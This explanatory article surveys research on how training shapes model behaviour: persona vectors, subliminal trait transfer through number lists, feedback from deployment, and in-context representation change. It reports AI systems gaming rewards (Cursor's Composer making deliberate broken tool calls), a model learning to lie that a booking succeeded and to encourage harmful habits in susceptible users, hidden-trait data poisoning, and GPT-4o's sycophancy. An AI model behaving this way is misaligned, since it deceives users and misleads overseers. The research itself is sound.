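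Subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect. The weights must then supply 8 to reach 4, and the full 8 remains once steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt saw something like this in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24% to 50%, averaged over three runs, while steering with random vectors left it at or below its usual level. Nadaf's projection avoids the problem by removing the activation along the persona directions, so the weights can't compensate.

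Changing the training prompts can also remove the need for a bad persona. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, much like the educational control. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero. However, a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to ordinary prompts may still give them to other prompts. Nadaf cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which, after common remedies, misalignment still appeared when the prompt contained certain cues.

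### Tracing the responsible data

Persona features can also help find bad training data before it does visible harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The misalignment score was still 0% at that point, and the test detected a problem only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. *Persona Vectors* proposes screening the data itself by measuring how far each example lies along the persona vector.

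Vetter and colleagues looked for the kind of pretraining text that might have created these features. They ran a million web documents through their models and ranked the documents by average activation of each feature that had caused misalignment. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic commentary on many subjects.

They then fine-tuned models on the documents found for three of the features. Training on lightly edited human-written text did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on 1,000 of these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.8%, with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller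 effect. In Gemma 3, they produced a rate of 4.0%, compared with 10.4% for pairs based on the selected documents.

So the subject of the documents matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or the way language models write, and the experiment doesn't separate these two possibilities. It also doesn't show that these documents created the persona features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so Vetter and colleagues used a similar collection. A document can also strongly activate a feature without having helped to form it. A direct test would require adding or removing such documents during pretraining, which would have taken more computing power than they had.

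## How can training data pass on a trait that is not visible in it?

In *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that shows no sign of it. This differs from bad medical advice or insecure code, which a careful reader could spot and remove. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, using a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). They have it continue lists of arbitrary numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "cat".

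In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, using 10,000 number lists and rank-8 LoRA. A language model also removed lists with possible allusions to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives. Across 50 ways of asking for a favourite animal, the original model answered "cat" 2.0% of the time and the students 67.7%, though the rate varied a lot between runs. Other experiments have found the same effect with misaligned behaviour as the trait or computer code as the training data.

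Cloud and colleagues also gave models hundreds or thousands of the examples in a prompt, and the models could not identify the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. Shuffling the numbers across replies sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, so the signal in that model depended on more than which numbers appeared.

Transfer mostly requires the teacher and student to start as the same model. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the 7-billion-parameter teacher's numbers, the change in the rate of "cat" answers ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. When they trained OLMo models on numbers from Qwen, and Qwen models on numbers from OLMo, the rate did not rise by more than 1.3 points for any of three animals.

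### One small training step

A short calculation explains why the shared start matters. Cloud and colleagues proved the original theorem, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a simple version that also holds for ordinary networks.

Let θ₀ be the list of weights that both models start from. The teacher's weights are θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave it the trait. The student will imitate the teacher's output scores on some set of inputs, which can be about anything. The *Jacobian* J is a table with a row for each of those scores and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that score rises as that weight rises. For a small d,

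teacher's scores − starting scores ≈ J d

If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its scores and the teacher's, the gradient at θ₀ is −JᵀJ d, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. One step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

η JᵀJ d

J converts the teacher's weight change into a change in scores, and Jᵀ converts that back into a weight change. The dot product with d measures whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

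d · (η JᵀJ d) = η |J d|²

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the two models had started from different weights, the gap between their scores would mostly reflect their initial differences.

This doesn't guarantee that a noticeable trait transfers. For example, a model might have two weights and one score, with J = (1, 0.5) and d = (0.2, 0.4). The teacher's score rises by 0.4, so the student moves along (0.4, 0.2), whose dot product with d is 0.16. If the trait's strength is the second weight minus the first, the teacher's change raised it by 0.2, but the student's step lowers it by 0.2η. This can't happen if the teacher learned the trait in a single gradient step, because d then points in the direction that increases the trait fastest. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) proves a result of this kind, but real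 teachers take many steps.

The effect can also be zero or too small to notice. If the teacher's change doesn't affect its scores on the chosen inputs, J d is zero and the student learns nothing. J changes as the student trains, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't cover the later steps.

Zhang and Chen showed that how well a trait transfers depends heavily on which outputs the student imitates. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to match the teachers' scores for handwritten digits only. Students with a small, fully connected network picked up about 41% of the confusion, while those with a convolutional network picked up almost none. In an easier test, students matched six spare outputs on random noise and acquired nearly all of the teacher's ability to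 recognise digits.

The calculation also does not cover the cat experiment, in which the teacher has a system prompt. That teacher has the same weights as the student, so d is zero and only the activations differ.

### The steering-vector account

Blank and colleagues fill this gap by treating the system prompt as a vector added to the teacher's activations. If that is roughly right, the calculation applies again, with the added vector in place of the weight change. They measured two average shifts in the residual stream on number prompts:

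v_teacher = average of [ h_original(cat prompt) − h_original(neutral prompt) ]

v_student = average of [ h_student(neutral prompt) − h_original(neutral prompt) ]

The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps, but it stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. Some of the similarity could come from a shift common to all such prompts, so the researchers also removed the part that different traits shared. Vectors for the same trait were still very similar afterward, while those for different traits mostly had a similarity near zero.

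Interventions suggest that these vectors help cause the transfer. Adding v_student to the original model made it favour cats, and undoing the shift along v_student in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. Removing v_teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer.

On this account, adding the cat vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and, as a side effect, slightly changes which numbers it prefers. The filter removes only the mentions of cats. The student can lower its loss on the numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, the cat vector would have different side effects on numbers, so a student based on that model would not learn the vector from these lists.

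A student can learn its teacher's vector without any visible change in behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers gave teachers no system prompt and added a chosen vector directly, in some cases a random one. Within 1,000 steps, every student's shift had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its teacher's vector. But a student showed a trait only if adding the vector to the original model could produce that trait. Similarly, for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector never made the original model choose the animal, and the preference didn't transfer.

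Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this account. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers learned the teacher's vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they acquired the preference. The low similarity for prompted teachers may partly reflect the choice of reference vector, which came from prompts such as "Tell me about cats" rather than from the teacher's system prompt. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which they froze the model and trained only a vector at one layer. That vector picked up the preference from a steered teacher's numbers but not from a prompted teacher's. A prompt changes activations at every layer, so one vector at one layer may be a poor substitute for it. Blank and colleagues also accept that a single vector doesn't account for the whole effect in Qwen.

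The two papers agree more about the side effects. When Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared, transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. This suggests that the link between cats and particular numbers is largely an accident of the weights, not something the model learned about cats.

### Why it takes thousands of examples

Subliminal learning experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether small datasets fail because they contain too little information or too much noise. They added a known vector to the teacher and trained only a vector in the student, so they could directly measure how well the two matched. One group of students trained on tokens sampled from the teacher, and the other trained on the teacher's full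 probabilities at the same positions.

Students trained on full probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists, while those trained on sampled tokens fell well short even with tens of thousands. So a few hundred lists contain enough information, and most of the rest of the data averages out sampling noise.

The noise matters because some parts of the vector barely affect the numbers. The first training step moves the student along F Δ, where Δ is the teacher's vector and F is a version of JᵀJ weighted by the model's token probabilities. Let λ be how strongly F responds to a particular direction. After k steps with learning rate η, the student has recovered this share of the teacher's vector along that direction:

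1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

If η is 0.5, ten steps recover 99.9% of the vector along a direction with λ = 1, but only 5% along a direction with λ = 0.01. After 500 steps, the share recovered along the second direction reaches 92%. Sampling noise grows as more of the vector is recovered, and its variance approaches 1/(Nλ), where N is the number of training tokens. With 10,000 tokens, the typical error ends up near 0.01 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second.

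Training for longer therefore helps only until the noise outweighs what is left to recover. With 500 lists, the error was lowest after 100 updates and then rose, while with 8,000 lists it kept falling until update 880. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as replies to new prompts, which also suggests that noise is the limiting factor.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report a result that fits the noise explanation. When students learned from a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred distinct texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. But Chen, Ding and colleagues studied only teachers with a small added vector and students that trained only such a vector. Whether noise also explains how much data prompted teachers and LoRA students need has yet to be tested.

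### Does it depend on LoRA?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer rose and then fell as they increased the LoRA rank, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) attribute the rise to using the same learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

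LoRA doesn't seem to be essential. With a penalty on large weights, a rank-256 student acquired the preference at least as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 student. Full fine-tuning can also pass on the trait, but it needs far more data. Tang and colleagues got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent in a 160-million-parameter model. Their result also counts against the view of Blank and colleagues that an adaptive optimiser such as Adam is necessary.

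Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the update favours simple solutions, and that these express the hidden preference more strongly. Drake and Eberstadt proposed something similar for misaligned personas. Restricting the update made the side effect worse here, although developers might expect a small, restricted update to be safer.

### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues also challenge the claim that teacher and student must start from the same model. They trained many students on filtered numbers and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from models without the preference.

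| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. The largest effects in Pythia often followed long training that also made the students worse at modelling language. Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number first. Replacing the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched these frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

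When students learned from a teacher's probabilities instead, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The student's training then includes the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss left almost no transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, so some of this transfer is closer to ordinary imitation.

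Ordinary prose can pass attitudes from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes normal-looking text that transferred positive sentiment about Catholicism, the United Kingdom or Stalin. But Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading such data, so the preference may not have been hidden.

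### What filtering can and cannot do

A filter can remove mentions of a trait and the subtler hints that seem to carry it between model families. Filtering works much less well against a preference spread over thousands of harmless-looking numbers, because no single example is bad. Examining the model's internals doesn't solve this yet. Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the animal in the original model's activations when it processed the number lists. The gradients from a steered teacher's data did correlate with the right vector, most clearly in Gemma, but the researchers already knew which vectors to check. Data from prompted teachers gave no useful signal.

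Filtering a teacher's text also misses traits passed on through a judge model's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained only on its own outputs picked up a judge's hidden preference through the judge's scores. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was built on a different base model. Using a teacher or judge from a different base model should therefore reduce the risk, though the results from Pythia and OLMo suggest that this won't always eliminate it.

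Developers can also examine the student after training. The Activation Difference Lens could detect a cat preference learned from numbers, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the student's LoRA update without access to the training data. Asking the student questions is less reliable because its answers can depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% under the standard Qwen prompt.

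## How does use after release feed back into a model's weights?

As of late 2026, a conversation with one of the main public models doesn't change that model's weights. Transformer describes deployed frontier models as frozen. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic guarantees that each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated version gets a new ID. Claude's behaviour can still shift slightly under the same ID, because Anthropic sometimes changes the surrounding software, such as its safety classifiers or the code that samples tokens. A product name is a less reliable guide to which version is in use. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all under the same name.

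New model versions arrive often. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. These belong to separate product lines, so each line changes less often than the list as a whole. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained models on live use several times a day.

Whether a conversation can become training data depends on the provider, the account and the user's settings. The rules below come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*:

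| Provider | Consumer chats | If the user turns training off | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May train on them | May still train on a whole conversation if the user rates a reply | No training unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | May train on them if the user's setting allows it | Keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years | Separate commercial terms |
| Google | Trains on them while "Keep Activity" is on | May still use feedback, along with the last 24 hours of chats | Separate terms may apply |

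Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had switched training on. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change in September 2025 to a setting that is on unless users switch it off. These rules cover what a company may do with a conversation, but they don't show whether any particular conversation affected a model.

### From a conversation to a new version

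The provider stores what users did and extracts signals from it, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit or a complaint in the next message. Its engineers turn these signals into examples to imitate or into a reward. At Google, human reviewers read some chats and suggest better responses, which is the kind of data used in SFT. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in RL. A training run then changes the weights, and the company tests and releases the new model. Users' conversations with that model provide some of the data for training its successor.

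Unlike a note in outside memory, which affects one user's conversations, a rating that enters a training run slightly changes weights that everyone uses.

Live use is valuable because some tasks and users are hard to reproduce in training. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel points out that a thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a programming project, but can't all try the same checkout on Amazon, which would detect and block them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor explain that they can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than the programmer.

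### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers test many small adjustments to training separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

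A small calculation shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval makes up 40% of the reward, the honest reply earns a higher reward, 0.800 to 0.780. Raising approval's share to 42.5% still leaves the honest reply ahead, 0.7875 to 0.785. A second increase of the same size, to 45%, puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.790 to 0.775. RL then makes flattering replies more and more likely, so a slight change in the reward can greatly change the model's behaviour.

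OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. That response was a poor check because the new reward had trained the model to win much the same approval.

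By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The new prompt changed the sycophantic model's activations but not its weights, so the same weights could produce more balanced answers when given different instructions. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a release.

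The company called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't report training a version without the ratings reward, the obvious test of that explanation. All its evidence is about the model's behaviour, so we don't know whether the update strengthened an existing sycophantic persona, as training on bad advice can strengthen a toxic one, or changed the model in some other way.

### Cursor's models

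Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. In September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion that a user accepted or rejected gave a signal. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

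0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. A separate filter could also hide poor suggestions, and GitHub's rival product Copilot used one in 2022. Cursor wanted the model itself to stop producing them, so it changed the weights by *policy gradient*:

gradient of average reward = average of [ reward × gradient of log π(action) ]

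Here π is the probability that the model gives to the action it took. The formula requires on-policy data, meaning data generated by the current model, so the old records no longer meet this requirement after one update. Cursor therefore released each new checkpoint to users and collected fresh data, a cycle that took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that users would have rejected. Jain presumes that the model internally represents the chance of acceptance, or at least whether that chance exceeds 25%. A probe could test this, but Cursor reported only the model's behaviour.

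By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In each cycle, the company collected billions of tokens from user interactions, converted users' responses into rewards, updated the weights and checked the new version for regressions. It released versions that passed, as often as every five hours. In tests on users, the method improved Composer 1.5 modestly. Its edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

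Composer also found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding attempts in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call was never penalized. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a difficult task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

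Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use, because real users have work to finish and react when a model doesn't help. Their argument is plausible for code, where a bad edit often causes a visible failure. It is less convincing when users enjoy the bad behaviour or can't see it, as the GPT-4o update suggests.

### Learning which users to mislead

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined the problem in Llama 3 8B, a chat model with safety training. The researchers used other language models to simulate users and rate its replies. After each round, they used the preference method KTO to train it on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

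In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model told them about the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

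The researchers then made only some of the users in the second setting susceptible. These users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and kept giving the rest appropriate advice. It still did this when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible, so it could pick up other cues.

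Averages can easily hide such a change. Suppose harmful replies raise approval among the susceptible 2% of users from 40% to 90%. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, and the other 98% see nothing wrong. In the experiment with 2% susceptible users, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by the user's traits, although nobody planted it.

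Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the model trained on the filtered data stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them. Training on user feedback also made Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters more harmful.

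The simulated users followed rules that the researchers wrote, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. The GPT-4o update later provided evidence from a real product that ratings can favour sycophancy, but OpenAI did not report that the model treated susceptible users differently. Williams and colleagues also examined the model's written reasoning, which usually justified harmful answers as good for the user, but written reasoning may not match the computation behind an answer. Comparing activations would be more direct, but the comparison would need to include conversations with susceptible users, since the relevant features might be inactive in all the others.

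### Training on text that models wrote

Use can also affect the weights without ratings. People publish text that models wrote, and developers may later collect it for training. Developers also deliberately generate synthetic training data, which OpenAI increasingly uses in some of its training, according to *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*.

If each model learns only from the previous one's output, rare material tends to disappear. An expression that occurs in one of every 10,000 texts has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 10,000. If it is absent, the next model has no examples of it to learn from and may use it even less. Researchers call the cumulative loss *model collapse* and have mostly studied it by measuring the quality and variety of the output.

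In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a model's features when it is trained on text from earlier versions of itself. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each time on about five million tokens written by the previous generation. A control version of each model had the same amount of training on fresh human text, so any difference between the two reflects the source of the text and not the additional training. By the fifth generation, perplexity on human text was 2.13 times the control's in Pythia and 1.46 times in Gemma.

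The researchers took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original model and applied it to every later one. In Pythia, it reconstructed the activations less accurately with each generation, compared with the control, and the decline was greatest for the largest dictionary. In Gemma, layer 5 stayed largely stable, layer 12 changed moderately and layer 19 changed a great deal.

Fine-tuning the SAE on each new generation restored most of its accuracy, so a sparse dictionary could still represent the activations once it was updated. The researchers also trained probes to recognise properties such as a text's language or subject, using either the whole dictionary or only its one, two or five most informative features. In Pythia, probes on the whole dictionary did about as well as in the control, but probes on a few features did worse, even after fine-tuning the SAE. The information was still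 present but was spread over more features.

A two-dimensional example shows why good reconstruction can't rule this out. If a property lies entirely along the first feature, an input with that property might have feature strengths (1, 0). Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the strengths to about 0.71 each in magnitude. Together the two features still rebuild the same activation, but neither represents the property alone.

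Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after its SAE had adapted. The two models are hard to compare, partly because Gupte and colleagues stored Gemma's weights only in bfloat16, whose rounding can erase small updates. They also trained only one series of models per condition and used no human text in the synthetic series, whereas real training data mixes human and synthetic text. The results matter most for tools that monitor features across releases. A company that often retrains its model would need to check that the old features still work, and low reconstruction error alone wouldn't show that.

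### Changing weights during use

Several research methods update a model's weights while it is in use. SEAL, which researchers at MIT introduced in 2025, has a model write its own training data. The model reads a new passage and writes notes about what follows from it, and SFT on those notes updates a LoRA adapter. An outer RL loop rewards the notes that lead to the best answers after the update. In the original experiments, the model learned more from these notes than from the passage alone, but over a long series of updates it lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages.

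*Test-time training* takes gradient steps on the input itself, for example by having the model predict part of the text from the rest. Some versions update only a small matrix M inside a layer. For each token, the layer computes two vectors, a key k and a value v, and adjusts M so that it returns v when given k:

M_new = M + η (v − M k) kᵀ

Suppose we use single numbers in place of vectors, with M starting at 0, k at 1, v at 2 and η at 0.5. The error is 2, so M rises to 1. If the same pair comes again, the error is only 1 and M rises to 1.5. Unfamiliar input therefore changes M the most. The memory module in Google's Titans works on a related principle, and Transformer describes it as updating when something surprising happens. If the system resets such a memory after each text, it serves much the same purpose as activations, even though gradient steps produced it.

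Google's *Nested Learning* extends the idea to parts that learn at different speeds. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes a design in which fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones pick up stable patterns, and deep layers stay mostly fixed. A prototype called Hope outperformed a standard transformer at predicting text and answering common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat a test-time-training model at finding a fact in a long text. These benchmark results don't show how the models' features change, or whether a model could keep learning through months of use. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, thinks the approach may reduce interference with earlier learning but doesn't solve forgetting.

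A model that keeps learning could also behave differently for different users, which Goodhart identifies as a practical obstacle. Tests before release apply only to the weights that existed at the time. Malicious users could also teach such a model to behave badly, according to Transformer. Cursor's method avoids some of these problems by collecting data from many users and testing each new set of weights before release, though this adds a delay of a few hours.

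People disagree about whether products need weight updates from use at all. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, though Anthropic's public models still have fixed weights. Patel describes the optimists' argument that longer context windows could make such updates unnecessary. An employee may need six months to become useful, but a model might one day have a record of those six months in its context.

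## What changes inside a model during a conversation, while its weights stay fixed?

A long context can stand in for a weight update only if the text in it changes how the model processes what comes later. In a transformer, attention does this. For each token, an attention head uses fixed matrices to compute three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far, and turns these scores into shares that add up to one. It then combines the values in those proportions:

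attention output at position t = Σ share(t, s) × value(s)

The sum runs over all positions s up to and including t. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 0, the shares would be 88% and 12%. The matrices stay fixed during a conversation, but the shares and values depend on the text.

Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so a new message can't alter the activations the model has already computed. When researchers report that a representation changed during a conversation, they mean that the same question produces different activations when asked later.

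### A context as a temporary weight change

Let a be the attention output for a token with no context, and a′ the output for the same token after some context. The MLP multiplies what it receives by its first weight matrix W, so the context changes the result from W a to W a′. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, asked what change to W would have the same effect with the context removed. They needed a matrix M for which

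(W + M) a = W a′

Subtracting W a from both sides gives M a = W(a′ − a). The smallest matrix that satisfies this is

M = W(a′ − a) aᵀ / |a|²

M is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA update. Suppose W is the single row (2, 1), a is (1, 0) and a′ is (1, 2). The context raises the result from Wa = 2 to Wa′ = 4. The formula gives M = (2, 0). Adding M to W gives (4, 1), which also turns a into 4.

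This simple case leaves out the path by which the residual stream bypasses attention. Including it adds a vector, much like a steering vector, to the equivalent change. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, again with a rank-one update, but leaves models trained on language for later work.

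M depends on the token, unlike a LoRA update. If another token has a = (0, 1) and a′ = (1, 1), the same context requires M = (0, 2). So in general no single weight change can exactly replace a context, although Dherin and colleagues found a fixed matrix that came close in a one-layer model.

None of this shows that a model runs gradient descent as it processes a prompt. The model never computes M, which only describes a different calculation with the same output. The equation also holds for any prompt and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained model. Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes, as each token arrives, as gradient steps, but they point out that any series of changes can be written this way. For example, if a weight goes from 3 to 5 for any reason, the change can be written as a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 on the loss −4 × weight.

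A stronger claim would need a loss that measures success at the task. The researchers found one for a simplified kind of attention with hand-picked weights, where the change equals one gradient step on the squared prediction error, so a transformer could in principle make such an update. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes also pointed in much the same direction as the changes from real fine-tuning on the same examples. It is still unknown whether anything similar happens when a language model reads ordinary text.

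### A map made from a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR* 2025) tested whether a context can rearrange a model's representations of familiar words. They placed 16 words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved at random between neighbouring squares and listed each word they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list and had it predict the next word.

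The researchers averaged the model's recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough text, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this, they used the *Dirichlet energy*, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

energy = Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|², summed over neighbouring words i and j

The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model first infers the structure and then uses it. Old structure can survive alongside the new. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the two main directions, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth.

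A simpler mechanism might explain the grid result. Barez and colleagues describe how a *previous-token head* copies information about each token to the next position. In the sequence A B C A B, the position of C therefore contains the information that B came before it. At the second B, an *induction head* attends to that position and makes C more likely to come next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposes that induction heads play a major part in all learning from context. On the grid, any word that once followed "apple" must be its neighbour, so copying always gives a valid move.

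The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* tests this by switching off attention heads. The intact model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered this to about 0.40, but the grid remained. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30 and broke up the grid. Removing 32 random heads had little effect. Previous-token heads mix each word's activation with a neighbour's, and a similar mixing step was enough to produce a grid from 16 random vectors. The grid may therefore be a by-product of copying, though this doesn't explain why it appears only after a long stretch of text.

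Copying may not be a full explanation either. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from two layouts and found both layouts represented at once, in perpendicular sets of directions. Changing the activations also changed which layout the predictions followed. They think the model infers structure and copies in parallel. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models often can't flexibly use the structure they have formed.

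### When "factual" and "false" change places

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied more natural text. Most of their experiments used the 27-billion-parameter chat version of Google's Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and balanced them, so that "yes" and "no" were correct equally often. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn and recorded its activations at the answer token. They trained the probe to tell factual answers from false ones, and summarised its results with a *margin*:

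margin = Σ [ φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer) ]

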